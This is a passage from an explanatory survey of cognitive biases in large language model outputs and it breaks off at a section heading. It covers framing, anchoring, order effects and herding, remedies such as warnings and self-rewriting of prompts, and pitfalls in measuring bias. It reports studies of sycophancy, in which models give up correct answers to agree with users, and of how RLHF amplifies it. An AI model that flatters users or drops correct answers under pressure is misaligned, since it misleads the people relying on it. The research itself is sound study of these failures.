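# Reducing specific cognitive biases in the outputs of large language models

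## What a cognitive bias is in a language model, and where it can be reduced

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. People use them to answer questions, compare documents and recommend decisions, but their answers can depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people and an official must pick one of two programmes. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The first programme could equally be described as one in which 400 people will die for certain. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave choices of this kind to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in four settings (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire). The model took the certain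 option every time when the options were described by what would be kept, but only 38% of the time when they were described by what would be lost.

Either choice is defensible on its own, because both programmes in the outbreak save 200 people on average and officials can reasonably differ in how much risk they accept. The bias is visible only when the two answers are compared. Not every model has it. Ge and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Chandramouli and Gernand, compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to the wording, while reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were not.

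### A fact about behaviour

The disease problem comes from a psychology paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), in which students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia answered it. Among those who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had already argued, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, that people estimate chances and quantities by heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work well but sometimes lead to serious errors. They compared these heuristics to how people judge distance by eye. People rely partly on how sharply they see an object, so they tend to err in a direction that is predictable from the weather, overestimating distances in poor visibility and underestimating them on a clear day.

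By analogy with cognitive bias in people, a cognitive bias in a language model is a systematic shift in its answers caused by something that should not affect them, called the trigger. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a single changed answer may be noise. Researchers therefore use a paired test, in which they ask the same item many times with and without the trigger, or in two versions, and measure the difference.

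*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias more narrowly, as deviation from a correct answer that someone can compute. That makes scoring easy, but it would exclude the disease problem, which has no correct answer. A definition based only on consistency covers more cases.

The difficulty lies mainly in deciding what should not affect an answer. The sum of two dice clearly should not affect a prison sentence, but a user's opinion can be relevant to an answer, since the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user has said. It treats agreement with a valid claim as a good answer, and counts agreement as a failure only when the situation called for correction or resistance. The view of a majority of experts is likewise evidence, though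 not proof.

The size of a bias also depends on which output counts as the "answer". Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice with probabilities attached and writes no text. On the original disease problem, loss wording reduced how often Jev chose the certain option only from 100% to 97%, but it raised the probability Jev gave the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. This shift is nearly harmless if software uses only the choice, but it is a large bias if software acts on the probability.

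Describing a model's outputs as biased in this way does not imply that it has a mind. Huang and colleagues use "cognitive bias" for patterns that resemble human biases but arise from statistical regularities in training text, rather than from habits formed under evolutionary pressure and limited mental resources. A remedy known to help people therefore needs to be tested again on models.

### Three groups of bias

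*Presentation effects* come from the layout or wording of a prompt. The disease problem shows a framing effect, in which the answer depends on whether the same facts are presented as gains or losses. In an order effect, the answer changes when the same options appear in a different sequence. In anchoring, an estimate shifts towards a number mentioned earlier. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice and then asked it to sentence a shoplifter on a scale from three to nine months. The average sentence was about half a month longer after a total of twelve than after a total of two.

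*Associative bias* is a judgment based on learned links between a group or cue and a trait, rather than on the facts of the case. In Tversky and Kahneman's example of the bias in humans, Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail. People judge him likely to be a librarian because he fits the stereotype, and neglect that farmers far outnumber librarians. In a language model, the cue can be a name, a mention of ethnicity, or something unrelated to any person. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models pictures unrelated to an investment. Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' stated estimates of the odds.

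*Social influence* covers answers that follow other people's opinions. It includes herding, where the model goes along with what other people or AI agents have reportedly chosen, and deference to the user, the sycophancy already described. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) contains a typical trigger for herding. A model compares two anonymous answers, and the prompt adds that "80% of people believe that System Star is better."

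Huang and colleagues instead sort biases into four families by supposed mechanism, so a preference for the first option can belong to different families depending on whether the model is comparing products or answering a survey. Sorting by trigger also leaves some cases ambiguous (a colleague's price estimate is both a number and an opinion), but it helps an engineer know what to look for in the prompt.

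### Where the biases come from

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on how language models fail at reasoning. It classes cognitive biases as fundamental failures, which come from how developers build and train the models and lead to unstable answers across many kinds of task. It names three causes.

The first is human text, which reflects its writers' biases. A model that learns to predict this text picks up the patterns. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated the stage of training at which this happens. Developers first pretrain a model on a broad mass of text, then finetune it on examples of instructions and good responses. The researchers took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned versions of each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then scored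 every version on 32 biases. Versions that shared a pretrained model resembled each other more than versions that shared finetuning data, and a second pair of models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that pretraining matters more than finetuning, at least in small models of that generation. It is weaker evidence that the pretraining text is responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

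Architecture is the second cause. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token draw information from others. Most chat models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of this over many layers. Take three tokens, A, B and C. In the first layer, B absorbs some of A. In the next, C draws on A both directly and through B, so early tokens are counted repeatedly. In the paper's idealised network, the weight of the token in position *j* (for any *j* above 1) is at most *C*(1 − (*j* − 1)ε)^*t* at depth *t*, where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1. This bound shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so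 the first token ends up with all the weight, regardless of the text's content.

Real models do not collapse onto their first word. Many encode position in a way that favours nearby tokens, which counteracts the bias towards early ones, and they have residual connections, which carry each token's own information past the attention step. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) added those connections to the theory and found that collapse was no longer inevitable. At realistic depths, the influence of a position often followed a U shape, with the start and end of the text counting for more than the middle. A model therefore favours certain positions even before it is trained on any data. How this affects a particular choice is harder to predict. In the tests by Sumita and colleagues, GPT-3.5 leaned towards the first of two answers and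 GPT-4 towards the second. The theory covers only position, so it explains little about framing or stereotypes.

The third cause is training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to score well on that reward while staying close to its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens if raters lean towards answers that agree with them. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is its reward and β measures how hard the developers optimise, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For example, if a model at first agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and agreeing earns one point more reward than correcting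 it, the trained model will agree 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. The increase in percentage points is largest where the model was unsure to begin with, and a model that had agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time at β = 1.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded three public collections of human preferences and found that raters lean towards agreeable answers less strongly than this account suggests. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common outcome and the lean was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral claims, the direction of the lean differed between collections. The two papers are compatible, since optimisation can enlarge a small lean, but raters seem to be only one of several sources of sycophancy. The Meta team found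 two others, which were automated judges whose scoring rules reward supportiveness or harmony, and user profiles that a deployed assistant places before the question. The profile can be removed without retraining the model because it is part of the input.

### Six places to intervene

Song and colleagues divide remedies into curating the training data, changing the training process, and steering or filtering a finished model. They warn that a bias removed in one context often returns in another. Most organisations that use a language model did not train it and can work only on the finished model, but they still have many options.

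A single request can contain triggers for all three groups of bias. For example, a purchasing officer might paste two bids into an assistant and ask which is better value. One bid comes first because it arrived first, and its cover letter has the owner's name on it. The file also accidentally includes a figure from an unrelated contract, and the officer mentions that most of the team already prefers the first bid.

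**Rewriting the input.** Before the request reaches the model, a person or a program can delete a team's stated preference, mask a name or cut an irrelevant number. *Fin-Bias* (2026), a study of financial decisions, describes removing the explicit rating from analysts' reports, then using a published list of several thousand opinion-bearing words to find and filter the remaining subjective statements. Rewriting the input requires control of only the prompt. Using a word list takes almost no computation, while having a second model do the editing adds a model call. Rewriting can also remove useful information, because an analyst's opinion may contain something the figures do not.

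**Adding an instruction.** The officer, or the developer who writes the assistant's standing prompt, can tell the model which bias to avoid. Sumita and colleagues used the line "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." No remedy is easier to apply, because it needs only a dozen extra words and no special access. But someone must know in advance which bias to expect, and at least four are possible in this request.

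The officer can lengthen the model's reasoning by asking for reasons before the verdict or, with some providers, by changing a setting for how much the model reasons. The officer can also send a second message asking the model to reconsider. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking the question in its title, because whatever a model has written becomes material for what it writes next. A written criticism can therefore change the following answer, though presumably a biased first draft can too. These methods make the output and the wait longer, and providers commonly charge by the token.

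**Combining several answers.** The system can ask the model twice, with the bids in opposite orders, and accept a verdict only if it is the same both times. It can also pool the answers to several differently worded prompts, as researchers at Columbia Business School recommend. Both methods need only ordinary access to the model, but two orders double the cost and ten wordings multiply it by ten. Combining answers helps only when the versions err in different directions. If all ten prompts include the remark about the team's preference, averaging will preserve its effect.

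**Checking the output.** A guardrail is a separate check on the input or output that can rewrite an answer, block it or pass the case to a person. It may be a fixed rule, a second language model acting as judge, or a reviewer with authority to overrule. Building one requires control of the surrounding software but no access to the model's internals. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, looks more widely at an investment firm's workflow. Its approach is to find where the problem enters, choose a control for it, and make someone responsible for reviewing the final decision. Guardrails add extra calls, delay and staff time. Bias is also hard for a reviewer to detect, because it is a difference between two answers and the reviewer usually sees only one.

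Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it runs. Engineers record the model's activations, the numbers passing between layers, on prompts with and without the bias's trigger, and take the average difference as a direction *v*. During use, they replace each internal state *h* with *h* − α*v*, where α sets the strength. Huang and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on proprietary models offered only through an ordinary interface.

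Retraining changes a model more deeply and takes more compute. Itzhak and colleagues found full finetuning so demanding, even for models of 7 and 11 billion parameters, that they used LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights. A developer can also intervene earlier by correcting the reward used in training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. Only the organisation that runs the training can apply this penalty. Steering and retraining can also disturb answers that were already sound, so whoever uses them must retest the model's other abilities.

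## Measuring a bias before and after a remedy

Wherever an engineer applies it, a remedy should shrink the gap between the model's answers with and without the trigger on the same questions, and it should not make the answers worse in other ways. The gap is easy to calculate, but several common mistakes make a useless remedy look effective.

### The procedure

The first step is to write two versions of each item that differ only in the trigger for the bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built such pairs for 30 biases. In one anchoring item, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must set a budget for promoting a new service, choosing an allocation from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The control version presents only this task, while the trigger version first adds the question of whether the manager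 intends to allocate more than 87%.

The second step is to put each version to the model several times, in a new conversation each time so that no answer can affect the next. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, drew ten answers per version and converted them into a signed bias score:

*s* = *k*(mean with trigger − mean of control) / (*n* − 1)

*n* is the number of points on the answer scale, and *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the same direction as the bias in people. Dividing by *n* − 1, the largest shift the scale allows, keeps the score between −1 and +1. For example, if answers on a 7-point scale average 3.2 in the control and 4.4 with the trigger, and the bias also raises people's answers, then *k* = +1 and *s* = 1.2/6 = 0.20.

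Malberg and colleagues use a slightly different score, which in its usual form divides the shift by the larger of the two answers. A move from 3 to 4 counts as 0.25 and a move from 6 to 7 as 0.14, whereas Kraishan's formula gives 0.17 for both. Scores from the two formulas are not interchangeable.

The last step is to apply the remedy and run *both* versions of every item again, because a remedy can change the control answers too. Rerunning only the trigger version halves the number of calls but can make a remedy look more effective than it is. Suppose a warning makes the model more cautious and lowers every answer by half a point. The control and trigger means become 2.7 and 3.9, and the bias is still 0.20. If the new trigger mean were compared with the old control mean of 3.2, the score would be 0.7/6, or about 0.12, and the warning would seem to have removed 40% of the bias. Kraishan's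 test of a remedy, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering, has this weakness because it compares the new answers with the original control.

Each item also needs more than one wording. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a false-belief test on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises sycophancy benchmarks because each fixes the number of turns and the content of the user's objection, although earlier work had found that phrasing a user's input as a question or as an assertion substantially changes the result. A remedy that works with only one phrasing of the trigger may have changed the model's response to that phrasing without reducing the bias more generally.

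### Why both the sign and the size matter

Kraishan tested seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans, with a mean score of +0.163, but their framing effect went in the opposite direction, at −0.336. An auditor who tested only for the human framing effect would miss this bias, even though the models' answers depended heavily on the wording. Recording only the size of the effect would reveal the problem, but the auditor might then choose a remedy that pushes the answers in the wrong direction.

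The sign of a score also shows overcorrection. If a remedy moves a score from +0.20 to −0.20, the model is as sensitive to the trigger as before, but in the opposite direction, though a chart of signed scores would show a large fall. Averaging can also hide this sensitivity, since one item at +0.4 and another at −0.4 average to zero.

Chance differences between answers raise the average absolute score. When Malberg and colleagues ran a program that chose options at random, its average signed score was 0.00, correctly indicating no bias, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 language models they tested. A remedy that only made a model's answers less variable would lower the absolute score without changing the bias. One safeguard is to compare two batches of control answers, which shows how large an apparent bias chance alone produces.

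A bias score with a surprising sign is also a reason to check the scoring. Malberg and colleagues found a positive framing score in all 20 of their models, between 0.10 and 0.55. Kraishan, using items from the same benchmark, found a negative score in all seven models tested. Newer models, repeated sampling or the small number of items might explain the difference, but Kraishan's data cannot separate these explanations. A mistake in *k*, or in the handling of items with reversed answer scales, would also flip the sign of every model's score. Reading some raw answers is worthwhile before building a remedy around such a result.

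### False gains

Most false gains come from random variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that an experimenter who takes one answer per prompt will credit the prompt with differences that come from sampling. The error is worst when the experimenter also uses those noisy answers to choose which items to study. For example, a model that answers two-option questions by tossing a coin has no bias. But if it is asked 400 items once with the trigger and once without, about 100 will shift in the predicted direction by luck. An engineer who keeps those 100 as the "biased items", adds a useless instruction and asks both versions again will see about 25 shift, an apparent reduction of 75%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Experimenters can avoid it by choosing the items before seeing any answers, or by measuring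 the baseline again after choosing.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, observed the same effect in conversations. They gave each model a transcript containing an answer that the model itself seldom gave, followed by a user's remark. Nine of the ten models in their main comparison returned to their usual answer 33 to 77 percentage points more often than without the remark, almost regardless of what the remark said. Someone counting changed answers would have mistaken this for deference to the user.

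Repeated answers to one question share that question's quirks. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that treating them as separate participants exaggerates the sample size and makes intervals too narrow. If an experimenter asks each of 5 questions 100 times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 answers carry about as much information as 10 independent ones (500 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 10). The independent unit is the question, so the analyst should average the answers to each question before comparing questions.

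Kraishan made 12,350 calls but had only 30 items, five for each of six biases. The instruction to restate the numbers lowered anchoring on all five anchoring items, by 0.015 on average, yet the result had a *p*-value of .057. (The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the remedy did nothing, and researchers usually want it below .05.) A simpler test, which only counts how many items improved, could not have produced a *p*-value below .05, because even five improvements out of five give a two-sided value of 2 × (1/2)^5, or .0625. That test needs at least six items, and with six, every one must improve.

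When the outcome is a yes or a no, McNemar's test can be used on paired answers, and it counts only the pairs whose answers differ. If 30 of 200 pairs change towards the bias and 10 change away from it, the statistic is (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10, well above 3.84, the value that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses this test with 95% intervals. On one of its measures of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, GPT-5.6 Sol shifted by 42.0 percentage points (34.6 to 48.6) and Claude Opus 5 by −2.0 (−4.8 to +0.7). The interval for Opus 5 includes zero, so the test detected no bias, although a small one could still exist.

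**Unusable answers.** Models sometimes refuse, ramble or ignore the answer format, so software cannot extract a choice. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for one estimate with asking for five weighted ones. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low reasoning setting, the change of format altered the effect of learning an outcome by 1.64 percentage points across 89 items (*p* = .011). A ninetieth item had no usable answer. When Jhang filled that gap with the least favourable value possible, the difference fell to 1.14 points and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .17).

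Missing answers can make a model look less biased than it is. The smallest model in the Malberg study, Llama 3.2 1B, had an average signed score of 0.03, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests. *Cognitive Bias Signatures* leaves out Claude Fable 5's confirmation results because too many answers were missing. Anyone testing a remedy should report the share of unusable answers before and after, since a remedy that causes refusals on the hardest items will seem to have removed the bias on them.

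**Trying many remedies.** Prompts are quick to write, so engineers try dozens. If someone tests 20 useless wordings at the usual .05 threshold, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Lin recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance and applying Holm's correction to them. This correction compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with .05/*m*, the next with .05/(*m* − 1), and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its threshold. The chosen wording should then be tested on items that were not used to choose it.

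Jhang also set in advance the smallest effect that would matter, which was 5 percentage points for most of the probability questions. Of 45 planned tests, covering both the biases and the change of format, 11 held up and only one showed an effect clearly above its threshold. In that test, asking gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for five estimates increased one kind of error by about 10 points.

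The choice of questions also affects the score. An opposing opinion from the user moved Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts by 25.5 points across Huang and Zhang's 240 moral questions, but by 91.7 points on the ten where its answers were already divided. A benchmark full of easy questions will therefore show little bias. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may change its answer less often simply because its first choice had a larger lead over the alternative, so it compares models on items where that lead is similar.

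### Consistent answers can be wrong

Consistency and correctness need separate measurements, because a model that always picks the middle option has a bias score of zero on every item but is useless. One of Jhang's designs measures both with the same questions. The model is given either the success rates for two groups or the matching failure rates, and must work out the combined success rate either way. Suppose the right answer is 46%. A model that answers 60% under both wordings is perfectly consistent but 14 points off. One that answers 44% and 48% is slightly inconsistent but only 2 points off each time, which makes it the better model for most purposes.

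A remedy can improve one measure while worsening the other. In another of Jhang's experiments, asking models to answer on a smaller numerical scale sharply reduced how often they repeated a figure from the prompt. This looked like less anchoring, but the smaller scale also increased the error in their probabilities.

The distinction matters just as much when a user objects to an answer. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang saw one model recalculate and correct its mistakes under pressure, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Counting only the changed answers would not distinguish these two models. When a question has no correct answer, as with the disease problem, the tester can measure only consistency on it, and should measure accuracy on separate questions that do have correct answers.

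### When a shift is an error

The bias score assumes that the trigger carries no relevant information, but often it does. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%, and a colleague who is right 80% of the time on such questions independently picks B. The odds of A against B change from 60:40 to (60 × 20):(40 × 80), which puts B at 73%, so the model should switch to B. If the colleague had chosen by tossing a coin, the odds would stay at 60:40 and switching would be an error.

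A prompt can also imply more than its writer intended. Lin describes an experiment in which a product costs $8 instead of $5. A model may infer that competitors' prices and the wider economy have changed too, and adjust its answer accordingly. Kraishan's items may have a similar problem. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, had the largest reversed score, −0.586, and Kraishan notes that someone who maximised the average payoff would produce the same reversal. If so, the two versions of the item were not equivalent, and a perfectly rational model would not score zero.

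The best way to settle this is to vary the source of the cue. Jhang gave models a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low and attributed it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". Only the response to the random number is clearly a bias. A model that can already produce the right figure may reasonably ignore both. A separate experiment on everyday decisions had three versions. In two of them, Jhang labelled one option as the status quo or filled it in as the default, and said the assignment was random. In the third, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended the option. None of the planned tests confirmed an effect of the random labels, but the adviser's recommendation moved every model by more than 5 points.

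By this stricter standard, a good remedy reduces the model's response to the random cue while preserving its response to the informed one. A remedy that suppresses both has taught the model to ignore evidence.

### Two large benchmarks

Malberg and colleagues chose their 30 biases from a chart of 188, mainly by how often management research mentions them. They combined 25 industries with 8 management positions each to get 200 scenarios, and GPT-4o filled in the details. Five variants of each bias in each scenario gave 30,000 paired tests. The team checked 300 of the tests by hand and found flaws in three. They ran the tests on 20 models available in 2024, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 405B.

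Every bias appeared in at least some of the models. For two biases, the models leaned strongly in the opposite direction from people. One was status quo bias, where the models preferred change. The strength of a model's biases had no clear relationship to its size or general ability. The benchmark's main limitation is that all 1,000 tests of a given bias come from a single pair of templates, so a flaw in the templates would affect every test, even though the scenarios vary. The team also took only one answer per version, at the least random setting, so the averages are more trustworthy than the result of any single test.

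Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models on eight biases. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates, filled each in 25 ways, and asked every resulting question at five levels of detail. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Alibaba's very small Qwen2.5-0.5B.

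These percentages do not measure the same thing as a bias score, because the study has no control prompts. In the paper's example of framing, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate, and choosing the second counts as biased. A model that is bad at subtraction would make the same choice. The scoring also counts an irrelevant answer as "not biased", so a model that misunderstands the question can appear to resist the bias.

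Larger models did better, with just over half of the improvement coming between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and smaller gains after that. Knipper and colleagues say size can reduce bias by up to 39.5%, but that figure equals the gap between the best and worst of the 45 models, which differ in much more than size. In their regressions, size explained about 20% of the variation for one bias, reading good or bad intentions into ambiguous events, and 12% or less for each of the others. Malberg and colleagues found no such trend, possibly because of the missing controls, since larger models also make fewer ordinary mistakes.

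More detailed prompts lowered the average share of biased answers from 39.0% to 34.5%. The extra detail included both background facts and requests to be objective, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Availability bias, judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, fell from 27.8% to 12.9%. Overattribution, explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances, got worse, which a single overall score would not have shown. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 8.8%, but its table of averages shows a rise from 33.3% to 47.7%.

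No one measure suits every bias. In their CogBias benchmark, Huang and colleagues use a different measure for each family of biases and warn against comparing the sizes of biases across families. Their score for position independence is 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is how often the model picks the first option. This works for questions with two options, but their survey questions often have more. Chance would put *p* at 36.8%, so a model with no order bias would score 0.74 instead of 1.

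| Type of bias | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Order effect | Swap-flip rate: the share of items where the chosen option changes when the options trade places |
| Framing effect | Framing disparity: the difference in choices or estimates between the positive and negative wording |
| Anchoring | Anchoring index: the gap between estimates after a high and a low number, divided by the gap between the numbers |
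| Stereotyped association | The share of stereotyped answers when the facts are unclear, with accuracy when they are clear |
| Herding | Flip rate towards the reported majority, minus the rate with no majority shown; for spread-out answers, the divergence between the two distributions |
| Deference to the user | Flip rate after the user's opinion, minus the rate with that line deleted, counted separately for right and wrong first answers |
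| Any bias on a rating scale | The signed score *s*, with its absolute size |

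## Warnings, self-rewriting and longer reasoning as general remedies

People who find a bias in a model's answers usually try a general remedy first, such as warning the model, asking it to clean up the prompt, giving it longer to reason, or requesting several answers. These remedies require no theory of how the bias arises and can be applied through any ordinary interface. They tend to help when the bias is triggered by a sentence the model can delete, or when a calculation settles the question. They tend to fail when the model has to guess how far the trigger has shifted its answer and correct for it.

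### Warnings

Sumita and colleagues borrowed two prompts from crowdsourcing, in which many people label data for small payments. AwaRe (Awareness Reminder), the awareness instruction described earlier, names a bias and asks the model to keep it in mind. SoPro (Social Projection) asks for an answer "according to how you believe the majority of people would answer", in the hope of replacing individual leanings with a wider consensus. They tested both prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which compared pairs of texts 12,000 times for each of six biases.

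They concluded that AwaRe reduced the biases and that SoPro had little effect. But SoPro made herding much worse. Each pair of texts appeared twice, once with a line saying that most people preferred the first text and once with a line saying that most preferred the second. GPT-3.5 followed the reported majority both times for 52.4% of pairs without SoPro and 95.5% with it. SoPro is a request for the majority's opinion, and the added line supplies one, so the model was arguably following the prompt.

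Huang and colleagues had much less consistent results with warnings on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024. A warning raised position independence by 40.5 percentage points on opinion-survey questions, which test what they call response biases, and raised accuracy by 5.9 points on questions that invite a social stereotype. It had almost no effect when the models judged which of two texts was better (−1.1 points for accuracy and −0.9 for position independence). On questions that test judgment biases, such as anchoring or the sunk cost fallacy, accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

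The paper defines each of these effects as the score on a "neutral" prompt minus the score on a "biased" one, but the neutral prompt still contains the text that triggers the bias. In one example, a supply-chain manager estimates a product's chance of failure after reading about another firm's failed product. Both versions mention the failure, and the neutral one only adds an instruction to "base your decision only on the objective facts". The figures therefore compare the same biased prompt with and without a warning. This is a fair test of the warning, but it does not show how much of the bias remains.

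The warning may account for little of the largest gain. In the example for survey questions, the neutral version adds a statement that the options are in random order and also reorders them. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will "get better", wherever that option appears. If the option always comes first, the model picks the first of three options every time and scores 0 for position independence. Once the options are shuffled, it picks the first one a third of the time and scores 0.67, although its behaviour has not changed.

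The gain on stereotypes has a different weakness: the warning nearly supplies the correct answer. The instruction is "Use only the given facts. Avoid stereotypes. Say 'Unknown' if unsure." The accuracy figure counts only ambiguous questions, on which some form of "unknown" is correct, so a model that answered "unknown" to everything would score perfectly. Testing whether the warning causes overcorrection requires questions where the facts are clear.

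For judgment biases, an answer counts as correct if it matches the model's answer without the trigger. The warning's effect varied widely by bias. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing, but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on hyperbolic discounting (placing too much value on rewards that come soon) and from 82.4% to 62.8% on the disposition effect (selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost). Huang and colleagues suggest that the warning interferes with sound rules of thumb about money and time. But they added it only to the prompts with the trigger, not to the controls, so a general increase in caution could also explain the drops.

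The failure on order effects is easier to interpret, because the warning stated that the order was random and irrelevant. The model presumably could not use this information, because a single prompt does not show which of its preferences came from the order and which from the texts.

### Letting the model rewrite its prompt

A model may be able to remove a biasing detail from a prompt even if it cannot ignore that detail. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, proposed a method called self-help, in which the model rewrites a prompt to remove anything that could bias the reader and then answers the new version. Their test set, BiasBuster, has 13,465 prompts about university admissions. One mentions that student A once did a summer internship in the lab, but not whether it went well. In another, the model must decide whether to *reject* a student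 rather than whether to admit one. The researchers reported that self-help reduced biased answers without requiring hand-written examples for each bias.

The method suits some of their tests better than others. A rewriter can delete the internship or ask neutrally for a decision. It can't do much about a preference for the first option in a list, because a rewritten list also has a first option. In their anchoring test, the model's own earlier decisions in the same conversation trigger the bias, so rewriting the latest question wouldn't remove them.

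Another weakness appears when a prompt contains several triggers. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a self-adaptive method meant to fix it. The model first splits the prompt into sentences and decides whether each could bias a decision. If any could, it names the bias and explains its choice. It then rewrites the prompt using that analysis and repeats all three steps on the new version until it finds nothing more to remove.

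Lyu and colleagues tested the method on questions about finance, biomedicine and law, with up to three planted sentences that favoured the wrong answer. One sentence said that 70% of the questions in the set had that answer. Another said that most people chose it. The third said that wrongly choosing the other option would be severely punished, but wrongly choosing this answer would not be punished. The table gives the percentage of finance questions that two of their models answered correctly.

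| Remedy | GPT-3.5 Turbo, majority claim only | GPT-3.5 Turbo, all three | GPT-4o, majority claim only | GPT-4o, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 1.6 | 87.0 | 19.0 |
| One-line warning | 65.0 | 6.2 | 94.0 | 50.0 |
| Self-help | 36.8 | 45.6 | 92.0 | 88.0 |
| Self-adaptive rewriting | 86.0 | 84.8 | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The warning, "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias", raised average accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, by between 1.4 and 17.1 points. But it was unreliable when the triggers were combined. On biomedical questions, the warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 90% with the majority claim alone, but accuracy stayed at 0% with all three triggers.

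Self-adaptive rewriting had the highest average in all 12 combinations. Repetition matters, as a worked example with all three triggers in the prompt shows. Self-help dropped the claim about 70% of answers and told the reader not to fear punishment, but it left in the line about what most people believed, and the model answered wrongly. The self-adaptive method removed all three triggers. Removing the detection step, which also limited the method to a single pass, lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy with all three triggers from 84.8% to 64.8% in finance and from 71.2% to 35.0% in biomedicine. Stronger models benefit less from the extra steps. With only one trigger in the prompt, GPT-4o did about as well with plain self-help.

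These are large improvements, but the test favours deletion because every planted sentence was misleading, so removing it could only help. In real use, similar sentences often carry useful information. If 70% of the cases that reach a clinic really are benign, a doctor should take that into account. Unequal penalties are also a good reason to prefer one error to another. For example, missing a cancer may be worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

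Lyu and colleagues reported results for prompts with one trigger and with three, but not for prompts with none, so the rate of harmful edits to ordinary prompts is unknown. It may be above zero, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better without the detection step on finance questions with one trigger. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary changes by a model that is poor at recognising bias. The method also adds up to three calls per round. In finance, the first round produced 26.9 of the 35.9 points gained on average.

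### Longer reasoning

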